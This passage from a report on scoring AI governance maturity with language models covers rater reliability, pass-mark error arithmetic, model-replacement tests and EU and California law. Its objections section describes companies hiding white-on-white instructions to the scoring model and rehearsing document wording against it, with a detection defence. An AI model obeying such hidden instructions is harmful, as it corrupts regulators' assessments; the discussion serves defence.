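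The improvement is modest, about an eighth of the gap, and there were no independent human raters to show whether the new scores were more accurate. Some disagreements remained even with the definitions. On support for the regime, five models scored Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew Syria's government and now runs the country, at −9 or −10, while four scored it between +7 and +8. The models agreed on the facts but differed on which regime the question referred to. A maturity rubric has the same problem if it refers to "the organisation's AI system" and the organisation replaced that system a month earlier.

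### Concrete criteria and matters of judgement

Raters generally agree more when a criterion refers to something they can find in the text. In *WHBench* (2026), Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score AI answers to 47 questions about women's health. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.64 on whether an answer followed instructions, 0.50 on completeness and 0.45 on following clinical guidelines. It was 0.29 on communication, 0.19 on expressing uncertainty and 0.15 on fairness to different groups of patients.

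Part of that contrast arises because kappa falls when most scores are in a few categories. The judges gave the same verdict about 73% of the time on both guidelines and uncertainty, but kappa was 0.45 for guidelines and 0.19 for uncertainty. On fairness they agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was 0.15.

A bachelor's thesis, Liu (2026), *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, offers a cleaner comparison because people and models had trouble with the same scale. Two trained coders and a panel of four models scored 200 short speeches from the UK House of Commons. Agreement, measured with a weighted form of Gwet's AC1, was as follows:

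| What the raters scored | Human with human | Models with lead human coder |
|---|---|---|
| How well the speaker justified a position | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for social groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Response to counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The top score for respect requires an explicit affirmation of a group's dignity, standing or contribution, which a rater can point to. The top score for counterarguments requires the speaker to engage "substantively" with the other side's reasons, and raters can disagree about what is substantive. Liu attributes the difficulty more to this wording than to the models. "Adequate", "effective" and "appropriate" cause the same problem in governance rubrics. However, AC1 may overstate agreement on the respect scale if the scores clustered in a few categories.

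Turning a scale into yes-or-no questions doesn't by itself make a vague criterion concrete. Rubin and Grissom report that models matched people better on concrete criteria than on reasoning. This is clearly true for identifying which job candidate a principal preferred (up to 0.96). Their other concrete category covered whether an answer prioritised things like "school culture fit". Human scorers agreed with one another less on these yes-or-no questions (0.56) than on the five-point reasoning scale (0.79), and the models did no better on them than on reasoning.

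### Human and model raters on Chinese exam essays

Even with a detailed rubric and scored examples, models can score less reliably than people. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 30 US college students each wrote two stories and two emails for a Chinese exam. Two experienced exam raters and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the 120 texts on a scale of 0 to 6.

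For two raters and two texts of each kind, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with models. The models differed less than the two people in overall strictness, but they ranked the students differently from one another, which lowered their coefficient.

A panel of one human and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models, especially on the emails. But adding a second model to a panel of one human and one model lowered reliability on the emails, because a plain average then gave the models two-thirds of the weight. An organisation that combines model scores with a human assessor's should decide how much weight to give the assessor.

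The score needed four texts of each kind to reach a coefficient of 0.8 with one human rater, but only two of each kind with two raters. A third rater added little. The exact gap between people and models is unlikely to hold elsewhere, since there were only two human raters and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

### From essays to governance evidence

An essay grader scores the essay itself, but a rater who reads a policy is relying on the company's account of its own practices. Companies want a high score and could get one by describing their governance as better than it is. These experiments don't test whether a rater can spot an account that is incomplete or too favourable.

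Governance evidence is also much longer, since an evidence pack usually holds several whole documents, while the principals' written answers averaged 49 words and Liu's speeches had at most 200. Length alone may not be the main obstacle, because RAND's lowest errors were on the DNA-ordering logs, some of which ran to tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of words). However, those logs recorded the agents' work from start to finish, and a governance pack is seldom such a complete record.

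The findings on wording are the most likely to transfer to maturity scoring. People interpret "effective" differently in any kind of document, and human-written criteria helped both older and newer models. Scored examples should help a small, cheap model, as long as they don't teach it to credit undocumented claims. The advantage of a 0 to 5 range is too small to guide how a maturity rubric is designed.

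Splitting criteria could work better for governance than for essays. An essay fits in one request, but the evidence for one control may be spread over ten files, and separate questions let the tool supply the right files for each. However, each missing file could then produce its own "no". The essay study's result on the number of texts suggests that assessors may improve a score more by looking at more of an organisation's projects than by adding a third rater.

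### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a rubric awards level 3 if "the organisation has an effective process for escalating serious AI incidents". Two assessors could disagree about which system this covers, which incidents are serious, what counts as escalating and how well the process must work.

A better version starts by naming the system and the period, such as the customer chatbot from January to June. It lists what makes an incident serious, for example a leak of personal data or a customer's loss of more than $1,000. It then replaces "effective" with checks that each point to a piece of evidence:

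| Check | Evidence | Needed from |
|---|---|---|
| A policy in force throughout the period defines serious incidents and names someone who can switch the system off | Dated, approved policy | Level 2 |
| The incident log covers the whole period | Export from the logging system | Level 3 |
| The named person received notice within 24 hours in at least 90% of sampled incidents | Time-stamped messages | Level 3 |
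| The record states what that person decided in at least 90% of sampled incidents | Tickets or meeting notes | Level 3 |
| Managers reviewed escalation times every quarter and recorded any changes | Minutes | Level 4 |

The assessor picks the incidents to sample, so the organisation can't submit only its best cases. If there were no incidents, the organisation runs a drill and submits the record. The model finds the relevant passages and answers "met", "not met" or "not supplied". An answer of "not supplied" triggers a request for the file before anyone gives a score. Software calculates the hours and percentages and applies the level rule. The prompt includes a few scored examples, one of them a polished policy with an empty log.

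Someone still has to decide whether a loss of $900 that affected 50 customers was serious. No rubric wording can reveal an incident that staff never logged, so the assessor should compare the log with a source that the incident team doesn't control, such as customer complaints.

To test the new wording, two assessors and the model could score the same packs with both versions, scoring half under the new wording first so that practice doesn't look like improvement. An assessor could then report a staged incident at each organisation and time how long the named person takes to hear of it. That person should hear sooner in organisations at level 3 than in those at level 2.

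## What scoring error does to a pass-or-fail decision

A regulator licensing a company or a buyer shortlisting bidders has to turn a maturity score into a pass or a fail. An error of a fifth of a level can change the decision when the score is near the pass mark, but even a whole level may not matter when it is far away. To estimate how often scores lead to wrong decisions, a regulator needs to know the typical error in levels, which can be calculated from the reliability coefficient.

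### From reliability to an error in levels

Classical test theory, the oldest branch of measurement theory, treats an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E. The true score is the average that an organisation would get if equally qualified assessors scored it again and again. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, their variances add up:

variance of X = variance of T + variance of E

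Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, so the error's share is 1 − reliability. The error variance is that share multiplied by the variance of X, and its square root is the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose scores across organisations have a standard deviation of one maturity level. With a reliability of 0.65, about the same as the agreement among the legal experts in *AIReg-Bench*, the standard error of a score is √0.35, or 0.59 levels. With a reliability of 0.90, it is 0.32 levels.

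Reliability, like weighted kappa, depends on how widely the scores are spread, so the standard error is safer to use when applying results from one group of organisations to another.

### An organisation at 2.5 and a pass mark of 3

If the pass mark is 3, an organisation with a true score of 2.5 passes when scoring error raises its score by at least half a level. With a reliability of 0.65, half a level is 0.85 standard errors, and normally distributed errors exceed that about 20% of the time. With a reliability of 0.90, half a level is 1.58 standard errors, and the organisation passes about 6% of the time. An organisation with a true score of 3.5 wrongly fails at the same rates.

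| True score | One rater, reliability 0.65 | Average of three such raters | One rater, reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 7% | 6% |
| 2.9 | 43% | 38% | 38% |

Better reliability barely helps an organisation at 2.9, although a wrong pass there also does less harm than one at 2.0.

A regulator will also want to know how many of the organisations that pass should have failed. If true scores are normally distributed around 2.5, about 35% of the organisations that pass have a true score below 3 when reliability is 0.65, and about 16% when it is 0.90. Most organisations in this distribution have true scores below 3, so one that scores exactly 3 has more often been scored too high than too low.

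These figures assume equal steps between levels, which ordinal scores don't guarantee. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible when a scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced levels. The step from a one-off effort to a working procedure may well be larger than the others, which would put an organisation at 2.5 further from passing than calculated. The calculation also assumes normal errors of the same size at every level, but raters probably make smaller errors when there is no evidence than when the evidence is partial.

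Rounding can distort the decision more than either assumption. The calculation treats the score as fine-grained, like an average over thirty controls. If the tool rounds that average to the nearest whole level before comparing it with the pass mark, any average of 2.5 or more becomes at least a 3, and the organisation passes half the time.

Raising the pass mark reduces wrong passes but fails many organisations that should pass. To keep an organisation with a true score just below 3 from passing more than 5% of the time, a regulator relying on a single rater with a reliability of 0.65 would have to set the pass mark at 3.97. An organisation with a true score of 3.5 would then fail 79% of the time. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the mark at 3 and send every score within one standard error of it to a second assessor. An organisation with a true score of 2.5 would then pass without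 review only 3% of the time, but about 40% of organisations would need review.

### Comparing two bidders

El Emam and Goldenson wrote *SPICE* (1998) in 1995, while planning the trials of the standard of that name. In it, they considered a buyer choosing between two suppliers, and drew hypothetical scores for each with a band of one standard error on either side. Supplier B generally scored higher than supplier A, but the gap could have been due to chance, and a buyer who ignored the bands might have penalised A unfairly. El Emam later cited this paper and a 1995 study by El Emam and Madhavji on the reliability of maturity measurement when warning that unreliable assessments can lead to "quite erroneous decisions".

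The difference between two scores has a standard error √2 times as large as that of a single score, or 0.84 levels when reliability is 0.65. Two bidders with identical true scores would then score at least one level apart 23% of the time, compared with 2.5% at a reliability of 0.90.

The same arithmetic applies when a company compares its own scores from two years. In El Emam and Goldenson's second scenario, a company sees its scores rise and concludes that it has improved, when the rise could be due to chance. El Emam and Goldenson regarded a reliability of at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9, as good.

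### More raters or more runs

El Emam and Goldenson suggested estimating how much reliability would improve if several assessment teams worked at the same time and pooled their findings. The Spearman-Brown formula does this. Averaging K independent raters leaves the true score unchanged and divides the error variance by K, so the new reliability is

K × reliability / (1 + (K − 1) × reliability)

Averaging the scores of three raters, each with a reliability of 0.65, gives a reliability of 1.95 / 2.3, or about 0.85. The standard error falls from 0.59 to 0.34, and the organisation at 2.5 wrongly passes 7% of the time instead of 20%. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take five such raters.

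The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and the errors of three runs of one model aren't. Suppose a model scores every organisation 0.6 levels too high and its only other error is run-to-run noise of 0.59. The organisation at 2.5 then scores 3.1 on average, so it passes 57% of the time with one run, 61% with the average of three and 82% with the average of thirty. Averaging more runs reduces the noise that sometimes pushed the score back below the mark.

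Using several different models helps less than the formula predicts if the models share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models were correlated enough to make the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, the reliability would be 0.72 instead of the 0.85 the formula predicts.

A vendor could also make a tool look safer than it is by using the wrong reliability coefficient. If repeated runs have a reliability of 0.95, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22 and a wrong-pass rate of about 1% for the organisation at 2.5. But that rate leaves out error from the model's severity and from the choice of files in the evidence pack.

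### Twenty controls that must all pass

Under a staged rule, every control has to pass, so small error rates on single controls compound. If an organisation has 20 sound controls and the scorer correctly passes each one 97% of the time, the organisation has a 54% chance of passing all 20 (0.97²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. With 30 controls, the chance falls to 40%. To pass an organisation with 20 sound controls 95% of the time, the scorer would have to pass each control correctly 99.7% of the time.

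The rule does protect against weak organisations. If one of the 20 controls is really deficient and the scorer passes a deficient control 10% of the time, the organisation reaches the level only 6% of the time. A regulator could soften the rule in two obvious ways, each of which lets more weak organisations through:

| Rule | Sound organisation passes | Organisation with one deficient control passes |
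|---|---|---|
| All 20 controls must pass | 54% | 6% |
| A second independent rater scores each failed control, and either pass counts | 98% | 19% |
| One failed control allowed | 88% | 59% |

The second rule looks best here only if the second rater is independent. A model that misreads a file will probably misread it again, so rerunning it would pass few of the sound controls it had wrongly failed.

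If a strict scorer's errors cluster, so that it fails several sound controls at the same organisation, they affect fewer organisations and more than 54% pass. In the extreme case, where the scorer is either right about all 20 controls at each organisation or wrong about all of them, 97% pass.

A lenient model can look like an improvement under a staged rule. Suppose it passes 99.5% of sound controls and 40% of deficient ones. Organisations with only sound controls now pass 90% of the time, but those with one deficient control pass 36% of the time. A trial that included only organisations with sound controls would not measure how often deficient ones pass.

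### Testing whether a model can replace an assessor

Agreement coefficients don't say whether a model is good enough to take an assessor's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or a no. Applied to maturity scores, it works like this:

1. At least three assessors and the model score the same 50 to 100 controls.
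2. The researcher sets one assessor aside and measures, for each control, how closely the model's score and that assessor's score match those of the remaining assessors.
3. The researcher counts how often the model does at least as well as the assessor, and how often the assessor does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is higher than the assessor's share minus a margin.
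5. The researcher repeats this for each assessor, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three assessors give a control 2, 2 and 3, and the model gives it a 2. If we set aside the third assessor, the model matches the other two and the third assessor matches neither, so the model does better. If we set aside the first assessor, the model and that assessor tie because both gave a 2.

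The margin allows for the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the humans are experts, who cost the most, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model can therefore replace an expert even if it does somewhat worse. That makes sense for labelling research data, but a regulator has reason to choose a smaller margin because a wrong licence can cost far more than an assessor's time. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, including by the cost of mistakes.

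The choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and nearly every one failed with a margin below 0.05. A smaller margin also needs more data, typically 100 to 150 items at 0.1.

Scores that cluster on one value are a particular danger for maturity rubrics. In one of the datasets, people gave 89% of summaries a 5 out of 5 for consistency. Mistral, the only model that also gave mostly 5s, passed the test on consistency, but its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. At an organisation like Bhaladhare's bank, where most controls deserve a 4, a tool that gives every control a 4 might pass in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare scores.

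Careless human assessors can also make a model look good by comparison, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish how well the humans agree with one another. They also offer a version of the comparison for an organisation with a single trusted expert, which tests whether the model or a group of less experienced people comes closer to the expert's scores. An organisation could bias that version in the model's favour by recruiting novices who score poorly.

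The first test needs a good number of scores from each assessor, which is hard to arrange when different assessors visit different organisations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a test that needs at least three human scores for each item, from any combination of people. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, picks three human scores for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels.

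By default, the mixed panel's disagreement (1 − alpha) may be up to 10% higher than the human panel's, so if the assessors have an alpha of 0.65, the mixed panel's can be as low as about 0.615. The model passes if the mixed panel stays within this margin in at least 95% of the random samples. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The task affected the results more than the model or the prompt did. On one set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects in photographs, but none of the datasets involved governance documents.

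The test isn't meaningful when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before testing. Pooling raters can also hide a model's poor agreement with one group. On ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed against all the raters together, but only one passed against each of 13 demographic groups. A governance team could test separately against its legal and technical assessors, provided each control had three scores from each group.

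Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the assessors. Passing either test shows only that the model is about as good as one assessor. If assessors have a reliability of 0.65, a model can pass and still give a passing score to an organisation at 2.5 about one time in five. Omar and colleagues' test replaces one score in three, so the two remaining human scores reduce the effect of the model's severity bias. A regulator who replaced all three with the model would lose that protection. A sample of 100 controls from three organisations is also equivalent to a much smaller sample of independent items.

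### Separating severity from noise

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, takes a different approach. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a regression to find out why a model and a human disagree. It places each score on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints between levels from the data, so it doesn't need equal steps. For maturity scores, the position on that scale could be the sum of

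average + organisation + control + rater + (control × rater)

The rater term measures severity, and the last term shows whether a rater is harsher on particular controls. The researcher can add other possible influences, such as document length. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single estimate.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores from 1 to 10. In the first example, a researcher and a model grade the same 100 answers, and the regression finds that the model is stricter. In a later example with several questions, alpha between graders is below zero but rises substantially when they remove each grader's average severity. This shows that the graders differed mostly in strictness, not in which answers they preferred. Differences in strictness are much easier to fix.

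A regulator could use the fitted regression to calculate how often the model and an assessor would each pass the same organisation. This is useful because a common threshold for a negligible effect may be too loose at a pass mark. Dubois and colleagues mention this threshold, which is about 0.18 on the regression's scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If an assessor would pass an organisation 40% of the time, an upward shift of that size means the model would pass it 44% of the time, or about 40 more passes among 1,000 such organisations.

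The method has no fixed minimum sample, but small samples give estimates with wide ranges. Telling whether a rater is harsher on one control requires data on that control from many organisations. In the simulated example, each question had 50 answers. The regression uses the human scores as the reference, so it can't show that the humans are right. It also finds only the biases the researcher thinks to include. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without testing it on real graders.

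### Correcting scores with a human-scored sample

If a model scores thousands of organisations, assessors can score a small random sample and use it to correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for pass-or-fail judgements. The sample gives two rates: the share of true passes that the model passes, called sensitivity, and the share of true failures that it fails, called specificity. The corrected pass rate is

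(model's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model passes 500 of 1,000 organisations, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected rate is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%, and the results break down like this:

| | Assessors would pass | Assessors would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Model fails | 33 | 467 | 500 |

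With the correction, a regulator can work out that about 200 of the 500 passes are wrong, but not which ones. The correction is useful for estimating how well a whole sector is doing, or for deciding how many passes need a human check, but it can't justify a decision about a single organisation.

The human-scored sample has to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-scored cases produce a 95% interval narrower than 0.1, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. In the case above, 200 cases split evenly between true passes and true failures give an interval from about 22% to 43%. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with about ten cases of each type, followed by more human scoring of whichever type adds more uncertainty, which in this case is the true failures.

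An inaccurate model makes the correction unstable. If sensitivity is 0.5 and specificity is 0.6, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point change in the model's pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can be unstable when the human-scored sample is small.

Maturity averages need a different correction, such as prediction-powered inference, which Lee and colleagues discuss as an alternative and which can handle scores with many values. In its simplest form, it takes the model's average over all organisations and adds the average gap between human and model scores (human minus model) in the sample. If the model's average is 3.1 and it scores 0.4 too high in the sample, the corrected average is 2.7. With 100 sampled organisations and gaps that have a standard deviation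 of 0.8, the correction has a sampling error of about 0.08 levels. This method again treats the steps between levels as equal.

All these corrections treat the assessors' judgement as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. That is a strong assumption when two assessors score 40% of controls differently, as they did in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

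Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the share of good organisations changes, but only if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in later cases as in the sample. If organisations learn which phrases earn a 3, specificity could fall within a year. An old sample wouldn't reveal that drop, so a regulator would need assessors to score a fresh random sample in each round.

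## Automated scores in law and regulatory practice

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on AI safety frameworks requires a company to reach a maturity level. A wrong score could still influence decisions under both laws, because enforcers have to judge much the same documents that a maturity tool scores.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment. This establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online guide to the Act, sets out:

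| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if the provider has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Seven other areas, including education, hiring and access to credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
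| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the dates, postponing the requirements because the standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the listed areas and 12 months for products. The delay covers the requirements but not Article 43 itself, so assessors have until the requirements apply to decide how far to rely on models.

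Under the annex reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management system and examines its technical documentation. The provider could have a model score both, but it would remain responsible for the result.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body must give the provider a reasoned decision, with detailed reasons if it refuses a certificate. The European Commission's *Article 44* adds that providers must have a way to appeal. A score of 2 with the two or three sentences that Bhaladhare's tool returns would hardly be enough for a refusal, because the provider needs to know which requirement it failed and why. The notified body can also demand more evidence, run its own tests and visit the provider's premises, so it isn't limited to the documents a scoring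 tool receives.

Maturity could enter these assessments through technical standards. VDE, a German electrotechnical association, expects the draft standard prEN 18285 to help notified bodies assess the maturity of a provider's quality management system as well as its documentation. By contrast, a page from the Greek standards body ELOT on a related draft, prEN 18286, describes quality as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers.

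Compliance in this sense works like a strict staged rule, because a provider that misses one requirement does not comply, however well it does on the rest. If one of the low-scoring controls at Bhaladhare's fictional bank corresponded to a legal requirement, the bank's high average would not establish compliance. A notified body can use a maturity score to decide where to look, but it still needs a finding on each requirement.

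The 2026 regulation also put the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, in charge of most systems built by the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model. Before the Office finds a company in breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the Office's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

The right to see the file doesn't cover the Office's internal documents. If an official used a model's score as a working note, the company might never see it, even if it had influenced the finding. The Office could prevent this by placing the score, the prompt and the evidence pack in the part of the file that the company can read.

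### Laws that require safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they wrote. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

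Each developer covered by the law must publish a framework on ten topics, including how it sets risk thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A developer that doesn't publish a compliant framework, or doesn't follow its own, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

Under the law, the state doesn't grade the frameworks. A developer with a weak framework could therefore comply, provided that the framework addresses every matter the law requires and the developer follows it. Public scorecards such as SaferAI's measure weaknesses that the law doesn't penalise.

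A model's score could still help the Attorney General decide which developers to investigate. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A model could check every framework against the ten matters each year and list the changes, which would give the office another source of leads. The model could not establish from a published document that a developer had broken its own rules, because the evidence for that is inside the company.

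Redactions would also cause problems for automated scoring. SB 53 lets developers remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if they describe and justify what they removed. A model that scores a redacted passage as a missing practice would mark down a developer for protecting its security arrangements.

Scoring legal and policy texts with a language model is already easy. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 to score the SB 53 bill against a set of principles. It labels the output as unedited, but an official who relied on such a score would owe the people affected more than that disclosure.

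### Whom the limits on automated decisions protect

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

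The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

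The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU also noted that a narrower reading would leave applicants without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe them one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't give them one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

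Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks use the score. A formal rule that a person makes the decision would not have changed that finding.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a company can't invoke it to challenge a low governance score. A sole trader might have an argument if the score in effect rated their own conduct, as might a manager whose work a tool rated by name. Other organisations depend on different rules, such as those for notified bodies and the AI Office.

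The ruling is nonetheless a warning for a regulator that buys a scoring tool. If staff nearly always follow the score, the vendor in effect makes the decisions. The regulator would also be in the bank's position if it couldn't explain a score because the vendor kept the method secret. A contract can prevent this by giving the regulator the prompt, the exact model version, the files the model received and the rationale for each score.

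### What regulators do with models now

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, in June 2025. The agency said Elsa would speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and help identify high-priority targets for inspection. The launch announcement included no figures for accuracy or for agreement with human reviewers.

The FDA has begun to use AI in its operations, particularly during inspections, according to the trade article *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities* (Pharmaceutical Online). Inspections are the part of the FDA's work most like a maturity assessment, since inspectors also compare a company's records with what the rules require. The FDA (2026) keeps a web page of its AI documents and tools under the name "super intelligence", the term an executive order now requires federal agencies to use.

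The FDA has a reason to automate. In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). But turnover among its leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors, has concentrated on how audit firms use AI. In June 2025 it published guidance on documenting AI tools in audits and a review of automated tools at the six largest firms. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how these tools affected audit quality. The guidance does not test the accuracy of any tool.

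The FDA could test a model's risk ratings as part of its inspections by recording the model's rating of each site before the visit and the inspector's findings afterwards. A few hundred such pairs would show whether the sites the model rated as risky had more serious problems. The inspector would have to work without seeing the rating, since an inspector who expects trouble may look harder for it.

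### Cost, speed and equal treatment

Marino and colleagues cite estimates from 2021, before the AI Act was final, that an assessment costs about €7,500 per AI system and takes up to two and a half days. By one estimate, an assessment can cost up to 17% of an AI project's total expense. Small firms bear the heaviest burden because they have fewer resources. Bhaladhare's tool makes 30 short calls to a small model, which probably cost less than a dollar in total.

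The saving would be smaller than that comparison suggests, because assessors also interview staff, chase missing files and settle disagreements. If reading and scoring documents took a quarter of the two and a half days, a model that did all of it would save about five hours, or roughly €1,900. Checking the model's scores would take up part of that time.

The case for speed is more convincing where there is currently no outside assessment. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess themselves under Article 43. The European Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to these systems, but it must first consider whether the bodies have the capacity. If models let notified bodies handle more systems, people applying for jobs or loans could gain an independent check. A mediocre model overseen by a competent assessor may well be better than self-assessment by the provider.

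Models could also treat organisations more equally. At the aircraft company in the SPICE trials, the rating for quality assurance depended heavily on which of two assessors gave it. Using a single model with a fixed prompt would at least prevent one applicant from being rated more harshly than another merely because they had different assessors.

Scoring every firm with the same model also repeats the model's mistakes across firms. If the model gives too little credit to practices that small firms carry out but don't document, it will do so for every small firm, whereas the errors of many assessors partly cancel out. Firms are treated equally only while the model and the method of choosing files stay the same, as the AgentStripes reruns showed.

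A written reason for every score would help companies that want to challenge one. Human assessors often record only an agreed rating and a summary. But Shergadwala's models gave the same verdicts again with different explanations, so the recorded reason may not be what produced the score. An official can largely solve this by checking the quoted evidence, rewriting the reason where necessary and signing it, which gives the company a human's reasons to contest. This review takes time, which reduces the saving from automated scoring.

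### Objections and replies

Companies will write documents to score well. They did this with human assessors too, as Curtis's complaint about canned answers shows, but a model makes it easier to rehearse. The AI Act requires a provider to declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and choosing the most lenient. Nothing similar stops a provider from scoring its own drafts with a model as often as it likes.

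A company that can use the same model and prompt as the regulator could raise its score by testing different wordings of its documents before submitting them. If wording alone typically moves a score up or down by 0.3 levels, a company that writes 20 versions and submits the best will gain roughly 0.56 levels on average. That would lift a company at 2.5 just above a pass mark of 3 without any change in its governance.

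Publishing the rubric but keeping the sample unpredictable is a better defence against rehearsal than keeping the rubric secret. Secrecy would reduce rehearsal, but companies need to know the rules, and a refusal would be harder to explain. The assessor can choose which incidents to examine, ask for the original logs and test the control directly. Rewording a policy on human approval won't change how many test requests go through without approval.

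Some companies may hide instructions to the model in a file, for example in white text on a white page. A human reader won't see them, but the software that extracts the text will pass them on to the model. The regulator can convert each page to an image, read the text from the image and compare it with the extracted text. Any difference is a reason to question the company, and a deliberate one is strong evidence of bad faith.

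Another objection is that nobody is clearly responsible for a wrong score. The vendor can blame the regulator's prompt, the regulator can blame the model, and the model's developer will have disclaimed responsibility for both uses. EU law partly addresses this by requiring a notified body to issue the decision and give the reasons, whatever software it uses. The remaining difficulty is practical, because nobody can reconstruct the mistake a year later unless the regulator stores the evidence pack, the model version and the full output.

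Reviewers may also defer to the model. The operator of Bhaladhare's tool rarely overruled it, but this could be either because the operator deferred to it or because its scores were accurate. A regulator can test for deference by adding deliberately wrong scores to a year's drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 20 out of 50, the catch rate is 40%. Reviewers should know that the drafts contain planted errors but not where they are, and the regulator would have to remove any uncorrected ones before making decisions.

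The last objection concerns companies that use a model to write documents that the same model later scores. The model might give higher scores to its own phrasing, or miss an omission it would have made itself. *AIReg-Bench* gives a little evidence on this, because an OpenAI model wrote all 120 excerpts and four of the ten models that scored them were also from OpenAI.

Two of those four gave higher average scores than the median legal expert, as did three of the other six, so these results show no sign that models consistently favour their own developer's style. But none of the ten had written the excerpts, and the excerpts described their faults openly. A proper test would have people and several models each write documents about the same organisation, with the same gaps, and compare the scores.

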